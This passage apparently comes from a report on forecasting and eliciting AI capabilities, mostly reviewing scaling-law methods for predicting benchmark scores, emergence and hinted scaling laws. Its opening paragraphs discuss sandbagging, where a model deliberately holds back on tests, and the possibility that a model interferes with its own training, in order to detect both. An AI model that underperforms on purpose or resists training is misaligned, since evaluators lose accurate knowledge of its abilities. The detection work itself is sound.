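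The first condition is hard to meet when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has tasks for ten dangerous abilities, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back on only one of the five test abilities, the training may not change that, much as training on other tasks failed to unlock Oak. The developer can train directly on the ability in question, but then has to consider whether the training taught the ability instead of revealing it. If it did, the result overstates what the model could originally do, which is the safer error when estimating an upper bound.

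Poor demonstrations undermine the second condition. If human experts write worse solutions than the model could produce, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to do worse than its best. Experts can partly compensate by spending a week on work that the model does in minutes. But the best strategy for a model may not be one that people would use. On a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants, so imitating people might have made them worse. Reinforcement learning can find strategies that people wouldn't use, provided that the graders recognise good work.

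Even a good training signal may fail to remove the underperformance. Demonstrations are expensive to produce, and a handful may be too few. In reinforcement learning, a model that never tries a good strategy receives no reward for it, so evaluators can suggest strategies and check that the model carries them out competently. More speculatively, a very capable model could interfere with its own training. Some abilities may also be hard to draw out by training, such as learning on the job over a month, if the model developed that ability without practising such long tasks.

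There is some reason for optimism about the third condition. Redwood Research argues that "do not hold back" is a simple lesson, like "do not refuse", and should need few examples. The auditing game supports this, since one demonstration was enough to unlock each sandbagging model. Developers can test their own methods in a similar way on models they have locked in several ways. But such tests cannot cover an ability that nobody knows how to reveal, because there is no true score to compare with.

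A developer can also check whether a model is sandbagging by comparing its test scores with a forecast made before training, based on the trend from smaller models. A score far below the forecast is one possible sign of sandbagging, but it is good evidence only where earlier forecasts have been accurate. Testers wrongly suspected Yew, a weak model, partly because its apparent size led them to expect higher scores.

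An upper bound also applies only to the training methods and tools available at the time of the evaluation. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict the model if the results become more concerning. Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer can still repeat the tests but cannot withdraw the model, so the safety margin has to allow for methods not yet invented.

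## Predicting test scores from small training runs

Comparing a finished model with a forecast helps only if such forecasts are usually accurate. A developer makes a forecast by fitting a trend to a scaling ladder, which is a series of smaller models trained by the same recipe with increasing amounts of compute.

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes one team's ladder of increasingly large models, all with the same proportions and the same number of training tokens per parameter. The team tested each proposed change to pretraining on the ladder to see how its benefit varied with compute. Periodically, it combined many changes and trained the next larger model, which became the new baseline if its forecast proved accurate. A large run may have to repeat its best texts, while a small run on the same collection would see each text only once. The team therefore shrank the collection for the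 small models so that they faced the same shortage of data.

### Predicting the loss

Developers usually start with the pretraining loss, the average error of a model's next-token predictions, because it changes more smoothly than test scores do. The most widely used formula is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, while $a$ and $b$ set how quickly they shrink. The developer estimates all five constants from the ladder.

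Suppose that $E$ is 1.8 and that $a$ and $b$ are both 0.3 (all the loss figures here are invented). If the other two terms are 0.2 each for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, its loss is 2.2. Since $10^{0.3}$ is about 2, using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens halves both terms, and the loss falls to 2.0. Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so this improvement requires 100 times the compute. Another hundredfold increase would lower the loss only to 1.9.

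OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 are the best-known early example. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a version of this law that used only compute to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using partial results, so it was a fair test of the method but came too late to inform the decision to start.

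OpenAI also used models trained with a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's average score (the mean logarithm of its pass rate) on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It could not rely on the same trend for single problems, because models got worse with scale on some of them even though the average improved smoothly, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. OpenAI claimed only to have predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance.

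Loss forecasts vary in accuracy even when the training runs follow a consistent recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasting methods on Delphi, a suite of 88 training runs. The largest run used 333 times as much compute as the largest run used in the fit. Over the seven largest runs, the Delphi team's own forecast was off by an average of 0.018 nats (a unit of loss), while a plain fit of the formula above was off by 0.149.

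### From loss to score

Whether an error of 0.149 matters depends on how the loss relates to the test score. Forecasters often describe this relationship with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$S(L) = s_0 + \frac{s_1}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}.$$

Here $s_0$ is the score from guessing, $s_1$ is the most the score can rise above $s_0$, $L_0$ is the loss at which the score has made half of that rise, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is.

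Take another set of invented numbers: guessing scores zero, the maximum is 100 per cent, $k$ is 20 and $L_0$ is 2.0. The formula then becomes

$$\text{score} = \text{sigmoid}\big(20 \times (2.0 - \text{loss})\big).$$

The small model from the earlier example, with a loss of 2.2, would score 2 per cent, and the forecast for the large one would be 50 per cent. If the large model's loss turns out to be 1.98 instead of 2.0, it will score 60 per cent, so an error of 0.02 in the loss moves the score by 10 points. On this curve, the Delphi team's average error would move a 50 per cent forecast by about 9 points, and the plain fit's error would move it to 5 or 95 per cent. The same errors would change the score much less for a model that scores 98 per cent, because the curve is nearly flat there.

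Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the two steps on two targets, the OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained a ladder of 16 models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using less than 1 per cent of the targets' combined compute. The targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model on the ladder. Bhagia and colleagues predicted the loss on the correct answers to each test's questions, rather than the loss on general text. They then fitted the sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints from the small models' training.

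On eight multiple-choice tests, the forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On four of the tests, both forecasts were within 2 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, both missed by about 17 per cent of the actual score. The forecast error tended to be larger on tests where a small model's loss fluctuated more over its last ten checkpoints (a correlation of 0.82), so a developer can partly tell in advance which forecasts to distrust.

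Meta used a similar method for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the largest model's score. Bhagia and colleagues note that the forecast covered a single test, ARC-Challenge. Meta also used older, larger models to fit the second step, so the forecast did not rely only on small runs.

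The choice of text for measuring the loss also matters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) first measured it on documents held out from the training data, and used the resulting law to choose a batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update). A run with half that batch size did slightly better on the tests. Rankings of models by this loss and by average test score had an agreement score of only 42 per cent, compared with 93 per cent when the loss was measured on selected benchmark data.

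### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a smooth loss turns into an erratic score on multiple-choice tests. The scoring starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. It then compares this with the probabilities of the other options and awards a point only if the correct option has the highest probability.

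Schaeffer and colleagues followed these steps question by question for five families of models on 12 tests. On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability was strongly correlated with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90 per cent of questions. When they compared that probability with those of the other options, the correlation was this strong for only 40 per cent of questions. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

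Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict mainly because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 per cent and three wrong ones 1 per cent each, with the rest spread over text that is not among the options, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 4 per cent but one wrong answer 5 per cent, so it gets the question wrong, although the correct answer has become twice as likely. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting how probability shifts among the specific wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues think scaling laws for this may be possible. Switching to the Brier score, which grades the probabilities instead of the final choice, did not solve the problem, because it also depends on the wrong answers.

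Free-form tests have no fixed list of wrong answers, but a scaling law for average loss still can't be converted directly into one for average score unless the questions are about equally hard. If a model's loss on the whole answer to a question is $\ell$, its chance of producing that answer is $e^{-\ell}$. Suppose the losses on two questions are 0.1 and 3. The model gets the first right 90 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent, for an average score of 48 per cent. But the average loss is 1.55, which corresponds to a score of only 21 per cent.

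### Grouping questions by difficulty

At ByteDance, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, dealt with this by grouping similar questions. They trained models of 122 million to 12 billion parameters and ran each one on every question about 100 times. Questions with a similar pattern of pass rates across the models went into the same group. For each group they fitted

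$$y(C) = g + (1 - g)\,e^{-\alpha C^{-\beta} - c},$$

where $C$ is training compute, $g$ is the score from guessing, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the improvement with compute, and $c$ allows for a ceiling below 100 per cent. They set aside groups with no usable trend, predicted the score on the remaining questions, and used another fitted curve to convert this into a score for the whole test.

The target model had 70 billion parameters and was trained with about 27 times the compute of the 12-billion-parameter model. Across eight tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge, the predictions were off by 1.6 points on average and 2.4 at most. On the same tests, the average error was 5.3 points when predicting the training loss first and then the score, and 3.1 points when predicting scores directly from compute.

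This accuracy depended on results from another large model, which Xu and colleagues used to determine the curve that converts the score on predictable questions into the full score. Without those results, the average error rose to 4.0 points and the largest to 8.8, so the method did worse than the simple direct forecast. The extra model could come from a different developer, which makes the method practical for a company that is catching up. A developer whose planned model will be much stronger than any existing one has no comparable model to use.

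### Predicting scores directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple argue that forecasters can skip the loss entirely. If $Q$ is a score between 0 and 1, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, their law is

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

with $A$ and $\alpha$ fitted separately for each test. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.3, ten times the compute halves $-\log Q$. A model that scores 6 per cent would be followed by models that score 25, 50, 71 and 84 per cent, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The formula thus produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants.

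Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted their law to the smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute. Over 12 tests, the average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on one set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics. In a direct comparison, their law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two-step methods modelled on those of Bhagia and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues (2025) had errors of 4.4 to 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues think the two-step methods had larger errors because the second step magnifies errors from the first.

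Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted scores in one step from model size and data, the average error was above 30 points. But their task was much harder, because their jump in compute was at least ten times larger and their targets had about 380 and 570 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 to 200 for the ladder models. Krajewski and colleagues kept this ratio at 20 for their main law. ByteDance's comparison also favours direct prediction, over a 27-fold increase in compute, but nobody has compared the two approaches on the same models over an increase of several hundred times.

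Krajewski and colleagues also extended the direct law to repeated attempts, predicting the chance of solving a HumanEval problem at least once in several tries. The average error on held-out results was 2.8 points. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses a similar formula with an extra term for failures that more training compute would not remove. The paper notes that the number of attempts affects how predictable the results are, so forecasters can take this into account when choosing the number.

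### Forecasts made early in the run

Two methods from 2026 make predictions only after the main run has begun. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network on the histories of other training runs. The network takes a model's test scores from the first 20 per cent of a run and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens in a sample text, and predicts the remaining scores. It uses the individual probabilities instead of their average because two models can have the same average loss but do badly on different parts of a text.

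Across 66 tests, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid fitted to the loss, even though the sigmoid used the true later loss. The network also gives ranges for its predictions. Those meant to contain 80 per cent of results contained 77.6 per cent. Developers need such ranges to set safety margins, but most of the other methods don't provide them.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had models read expert solutions to problems. They measured how well a model predicts each part of the solution, for example how often the expert's next token is among its top five guesses, rather than whether it can solve the problem itself. A model may predict much of a good solution long before it can write one. Using the first 80,000 steps of a 1.4-million-step run, they predicted final scores on ten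 tests with a typical error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. The new measure was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, but it avoided the largest errors. These results come from a single model, OLMo-3-7B, so they do not show that the measure can predict a large model's scores from small models.

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Jump in compute | Average error |
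|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on correct answers, then score (Bhagia and colleagues) | Small models | About 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points |
| Training loss, then score (tested by Xu and colleagues) | Small models | About 27 times | 5.3 points |
| Compute to score (tested by Xu and colleagues) | Small models | About 27 times | 3.1 points |
| Compute to score (Krajewski and colleagues) | Small models | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points |
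| Questions grouped by difficulty (Xu and colleagues) | Small models and one finished large model | About 27 times | 1.6 points |
| Learned predictor (Hu and colleagues) | First 20 per cent of the run | Up to 5 times | 2.0 points |
| Reading expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | First 6 per cent of the run | About 18 times | 2.4 points (root mean square) |

The errors come from different tests and models, so only the three rows from Xu and colleagues are directly comparable. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and short programs. None of these studies predicted success at hacking a network, manipulating people or working on one task for days. An error of 2 points on science questions is weak evidence of how well the same method would forecast those abilities.

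### When the laws hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, were much more pessimistic than Krajewski and colleagues. They re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores fell with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to interpret or showed no trend.

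The two papers disagree partly about what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A test whose scores follow a steep sigmoid is irregular by that standard, because a forecaster who has seen only the flat part cannot tell when scores will rise. Krajewski and colleagues used a curved law that can fit such scores, and they chose 12 popular tests.

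The rest comes down to conditions that Krajewski and colleagues controlled:

- **One recipe.** All their models shared an architecture and training method. Lourie and colleagues compared two earlier studies and found that scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one but improved steadily in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.
- **Fixed data.** Both the training data and its ratio to model size stayed the same for the main law. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on ordinary web text alone, the models still improved predictably on general questions but stayed near chance in coding and mathematics. *LLMs on the Line* (2025), which draws on more than 6,000 checkpoints, likewise found that pretraining data largely determines how one loss relates to another.
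- **Scores above the noise floor.** They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, since such scores hardly distinguish one model from another. If every model on the ladder is below that level, there is nothing to fit, and forecasters need other methods, such as giving small models hints.

The two results are therefore compatible. Krajewski and colleagues showed that scores can be predictable over a modest increase in scale once these conditions hold, while Lourie and colleagues showed how often a forecaster who uses an existing test as it is will find no reliable trend. A developer can check which case applies by setting aside the largest models on the ladder, forecasting their scores from the smaller ones, and comparing the forecasts with the actual scores. Passing this check makes a forecast more credible, but the trend could still change for models larger than those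 on the ladder.

### How small the models can be

If very small models were enough, developers could run many more experiments. Training a model with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million, if data grows in proportion to model size. Earlier researchers had found that laws based on models below about 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace this mainly to poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far each update moves the weights.

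The loss law was fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested on models of up to 268 million. Trying four combinations of settings at each model size revealed no law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much tuning because few combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

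Poor tuning can bias a forecast as well as make it less precise. If a developer does the same small amount of tuning for every model, the small models will fall furthest short of their best performance. Losses then appear to drop faster with scale than they really do, which makes the forecast for the large model too optimistic. This resembles the elicitation gap, except that the shortfall comes from training instead of testing.

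Forecasts far beyond the data remain risky even when the training runs are well tuned. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it, largely because the estimates of $E$ varied widely. $E$ has little influence on the differences between small models, but it makes up most of a large model's loss. In the invented example above, an error of 0.05 in $E$ would change a 50 per cent forecast to 73 or 27 per cent.

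Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend small experiments mainly for comparing designs. They argue that models trained on the same data with equal loss have roughly equal abilities, so a design that lowers the loss is better even if nobody can predict the abilities. Xu and colleagues saw exceptions. At the same training loss, smaller models could score higher than larger ones, and scores also depended on how the size of updates changed during training.

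The argument fails when the data changes, and safety teams often want to study such changes, such as removing virology papers or adding records of cyberattacks. Patel and colleagues offer a partial solution. They compared 25 collections of training data by running expert solutions through models of 4 to 90 million parameters, and correctly predicted which of two collections would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model more than 85 per cent of the time. The comparisons took as little as about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. A developer could use this method to predict which collection would make a model more capable, but not how capable the model would be.

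## Forecasting abilities that small models do not yet show

Most of the forecasts in the previous section relied on small models that already scored above the noise floor. When every small model scores zero, a curve that stays at zero for another thousandfold increase in compute fits the results just as well as one that climbs to 90 per cent. Small models often score zero on tests of dangerous abilities because the tasks are hard. No small experimental model will take over a simulated company network, for example. Even among frontier models, success on AISI's Zero Energy range came in a single jump.

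### The dispute over sudden emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The paper lists dozens of examples. On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about $10^{23}$, so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task.

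When performance stays flat as models grow, developers can also misjudge what is missing. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without major changes to either, after training with about eight times as much compute.

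In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous ones show smooth change. For example, suppose a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then scores $p^{10}$.

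| Training compute | Accuracy per token | All ten tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10× | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100× | 70% | 2.8% |
| 1,000× | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10,000× | 90% | 34.9% |

Accuracy per token rises by 10 points at every step, but the score rises by half a point at the first step and 24 points at the last. On a test of 100 questions, we would expect the two smallest models each to get fewer than one question right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a more abrupt case, in which a test records only whether an underlying score has passed a threshold. The result then goes from 0 to 1 in a single step, however steadily that score rises.

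If scoring is the whole explanation, forecasters only need a better measure. From the three smallest models in the table, they could extrapolate an accuracy per token of 90 per cent and raise it to the tenth power to get a score of 35 per cent. The extrapolation would still have to be precise, because the tenth power magnifies errors. If the true accuracy per token were 88 or 92 per cent, the score would be 28 or 43 per cent.

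Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scores jump because the metrics give no partial credit. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were near chance, but they could not use this to predict at what scale the scores would rise. Scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to choose a category, so a lack of partial credit could not explain all the jumps.

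Later work found jumps in continuous measures too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all improved markedly only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The Brier score is weak evidence because it also depends on the wrong answers. Still, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had themselves allowed that some might be real.

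### Abilities that appear by chance

Some of the clearest evidence for real jumps comes from very small models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a public family of language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different random seeds, which set the model's starting weights. In one task, the model received a sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence without its last token, which it had to supply.

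All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this. At smaller sizes, some runs learned it and others never did. Successful runs learned it at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Because this probability is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump.

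Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to a change in which earlier tokens the model's attention heads attend to. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint had mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

These tasks were elementary, and Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one example of each. Different examples of the same task became solvable at different times, so an average over many examples would rise more gradually. This may also explain how pretraining loss can fall smoothly while a model acquires individual skills abruptly.

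Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar split when they trained hundreds of tiny models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure based on loss. A few runs succeeded at sizes well below the size at which success became the most common result.

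Zhao and colleagues also took a language model with 500 million parameters, reset its last layers in 80 different random ways and trained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies scored near zero and others scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model three times as large always scored about 25 per cent or higher. But the copies that scored near zero had failed to learn the answer format, so the experiment is better evidence about using a format than about acquiring knowledge.

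If runs either succeed or fail, the average score at compute $C$ is

$$\bar{S}(C) = q(C)\,s_1(C) + \big(1 - q(C)\big)\,s_0(C),$$

where $q$ is the probability that a run succeeds, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the average scores of successful and failed runs. Suppose that successful runs score 80 per cent, failed runs score zero, and $q$ is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent at four increasing sizes. The average rises steadily, from 8 to 24, 48 and 72 per cent. But a developer who trains one model of each size will most likely see scores of 0, 0, 80 and 80, which look like a sudden threshold.

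A score of zero from a single training run is therefore weak evidence that models of that size cannot acquire an ability. In this example, there is a 63 per cent chance that the two smallest models both fail, even though some runs of either size would succeed. Training ten models of the second size, which developers can afford because the models are small, would give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

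The developer also trains the large model only once. At the third size, each model scores either 0 or 80 per cent, so a forecast of 48 per cent would match the average but not the score of any actual model. A more useful forecast would give the probability that the model acquires the ability and the score it would then reach. For safety planning, the developer would have to prepare for a score of 80 per cent.

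Chance may matter less for large models, because larger models succeeded more reliably in both studies. Barez and colleagues also cite van der Wal and colleagues, who found that abilities generally appear at similar stages in different runs, though some runs differ substantially. Training a frontier model many times would cost too much, so there is little direct evidence of how much its abilities depend on the seed.

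### Sampling more and fine-tuning

A model may score zero only because the evaluator gave it too few attempts. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, solve a typical problem once in 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 attempts. If each model attempts 500 problems once, all three will probably score zero. With enough attempts, the evaluator would see the success rate rise tenfold at each step and could forecast a success rate of 1 per cent for the next model.

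Shengding Hu and colleagues use this approach in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampling each problem until the model succeeds. The drawback is the number of attempts required. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. Estimating $p$ to within about 10 per cent takes about 100 successes, or 10 million attempts for the weakest model in the example.

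Rare successes can also be misleading. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would be right on average once in 1,000 attempts. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam by their average success rate and by how many problems they solved at least once in 50 attempts, and the two rankings hardly agreed. For long tasks, repeated sampling quickly becomes unaffordable. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at an AISI cyber range costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. Smaller models would cost less per attempt but need far more attempts.

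Another way to get small models to show an ability is to fine-tune them on the task. Snell and colleagues found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. According to Barez and colleagues, Snell's team fitted a formula, which they called an emergence law, to how far the amount of fine-tuning data shifts the point at which the ability appears. They then used it to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would show the ability without fine-tuning.

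Fine-tuning can teach an ability as well as draw it out, but the method still works because the forecaster measures the effect of the data and then removes it. The thresholds with fine-tuning are also useful in themselves, since someone with a model's weights and suitable data could reach the ability that much earlier. The method's main weakness is its short range. A fourfold increase in compute may cover the step from one model to a modest successor, but a series of small models usually uses hundreds or thousands of times less compute than the target model.

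### Hinted scaling laws

Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford made the tests easier and left the models unchanged. They gave each model some help with every problem, measured how its score changed with the amount of help, and used the pattern to forecast a larger model's score without help. The hint level $H$ describes the amount of help, with $H = 0$ for the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

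- Truncation shows the model the beginning of a correct solution. At $H = 0.3$ it sees the first 30 per cent.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some words hidden. At $H = 0.3$ the model sees a random 30 per cent of the words.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger "teacher" model influence each token. Every model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, which determines its probability. The researchers add $H$ times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test, so $H$ can exceed 1.

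For truncation and masking, they removed the final answer from the solutions so that a model could not simply copy it.

With more help, scores rose smoothly even for models that scored near zero without it. More help also had much the same effect as more training compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore fitted one formula to both:

$$S(c, H) = \max\Big(F,\; L + (A - L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 c + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\Big).$$

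Here $c$ is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid from the previous section, this time running from 0 to 1. $L$ and $A$ are the lower and upper ends of the curve, $F$ is the minimum predicted score, and the three $\beta$ values determine where the score rises and how quickly.

The ratio of $\beta_1$ to $\beta_2$ converts between compute and help. If $\beta_1$ is 2 and $\beta_2$ is 10 (invented values), raising $H$ by 0.2 has the same effect as multiplying compute by ten. A small model with $H = 0.4$ would then score as well as an unaided model with 100 times its compute. To make a forecast, the developer tests the small models at many hint levels, fits the six constants, and calculates $S$ for the large model's compute with $H$ set to zero.

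A hint is useful only if it reveals differences between models that all score zero without it. van Adrichem and colleagues give the example of a bad hint that replaces the model's answer with the correct one in a fraction $H$ of cases. The score is then $H + (1 - H)S_0$, where $S_0$ is the score without help. Every model with an $S_0$ of zero scores exactly $H$, so the extra tests don't show which model is closer to solving the problems. If the hint is a partial solution instead, a better model can do more of the remaining work.

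### How well hints forecast

The main experiment used the Delphi ladder, with twelve levels of compute from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations and models of up to 25 billion parameters. It tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, their scores were indistinguishable from noise until about $10^{22}$ operations. The largest model scored 25.9 per cent.

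The researchers forecast this score to within 3 points using logit mixing and only models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations, a thousandth of the target's compute. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models' unaided scores was 13 points too low. After they added models of up to $10^{22}$ operations, its forecast was still 12 points too low. When they fitted the standard law to only the three smallest models, its forecast was too high. Whether it forecasts too high or too low therefore depends on which models go into the fit, as one would expect when scores near zero barely constrain the curve.

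Predicting the loss first did not solve the problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues used small models to fit both the loss prediction and the step from loss to score. The resulting forecast was almost a flat line at zero, with errors of 16 to 24 points. Although the loss kept improving, the step from loss to score was fitted only to near-zero scores. Adding stronger models from other developers fixed that step, but small errors in the predicted loss then produced large errors in the score.

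Truncation and masking are easier to use because they need no teacher, but they helped weak models less. Delphi models below $10^{22}$ operations scored at most 12 per cent even when they saw the whole solution except the answer. When the target had more than ten times the compute of the models in the fit, forecasts from masking were much too low and forecasts from truncation were much too high. Averaging the two forecasts worked well, but their errors may not cancel on a new test.

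The researchers also forecast how larger models in four families of released, post-trained models would score on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. Across these families and Delphi, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, the standard law predicted from two small Qwen2.5 models that the largest would score nearly 100 per cent, but it scored 12. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. The average of truncation and masking beat the standard law in 17 of 19 comparisons.

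Chance variation between runs also affected these forecasts. The 3-point result used the average of three seeds at each level of compute below the target. Over nine forecasts from different parts of the Delphi ladder, logit mixing had an average error of 3.3 points with these averages and 10.2 points with only the original seed at each level. A developer using this method should plan to repeat the small runs with different seeds.

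Hints can also help a developer compare weak models, for example when choosing between training datasets. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to rank seven models that all scored below 1 per cent on AIME. Giving the models a partial solution as a hint and one attempt per problem produced as accurate a ranking as giving them about five attempts without the hint.

The method needs a correct solution to every problem, with the reasoning written out, which may not exist for the hardest tasks. Logit mixing also needs a suitable teacher that uses the same tokenizer as the model under test. Forecasts were poor when the teachers came from within the post-trained families. Only Delphi was a true scaling ladder, with all its models trained using one recipe. The main comparison covered only tests on which at least the larger models scored above zero, so it does not measure how often the method would predict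 an ability that fails to appear.

Nobody has yet tested hinted scaling laws on long agent tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful run and letting the model continue from there. This might suit a cyber range with a planned route, where evaluators could start a model after step 10, 20 or 30. On a range like Zero Energy, which has no planned route, evaluators would first need a successful run by another model or a person.

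### Warning signs inside a model

Once training has begun, a developer can also look for internal structures that form before an ability does. The best-studied example involves induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it then will come next. Induction heads depend on a simpler kind of head, which attends to the previous token and usually forms first.

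Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 models on an artificial language with identical settings but different seeds. The models had only two layers, far fewer than frontier models. Between steps 5,650 and 7,400, they learned to continue repeated sequences. Howe set an alarm for when the previous-token head reached a certain strength, which happened a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared. After Howe calibrated the forecasts on 15 runs, windows with a median width of 300 steps contained the time the ability appeared in all 15 remaining runs. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

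Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new runs. It gave correct windows for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. But changing the training speed broke it. Halving either the learning rate (the size of each update) or the batch size more than doubled the time between alarm and ability. A proportional rule worked better:

$$t_{\text{ability}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}.$$

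An alarm at step 10,000 would therefore predict that the ability appears at about step 11,900. In a further test, this rule was correct for all five runs, within a range fixed beforehand.

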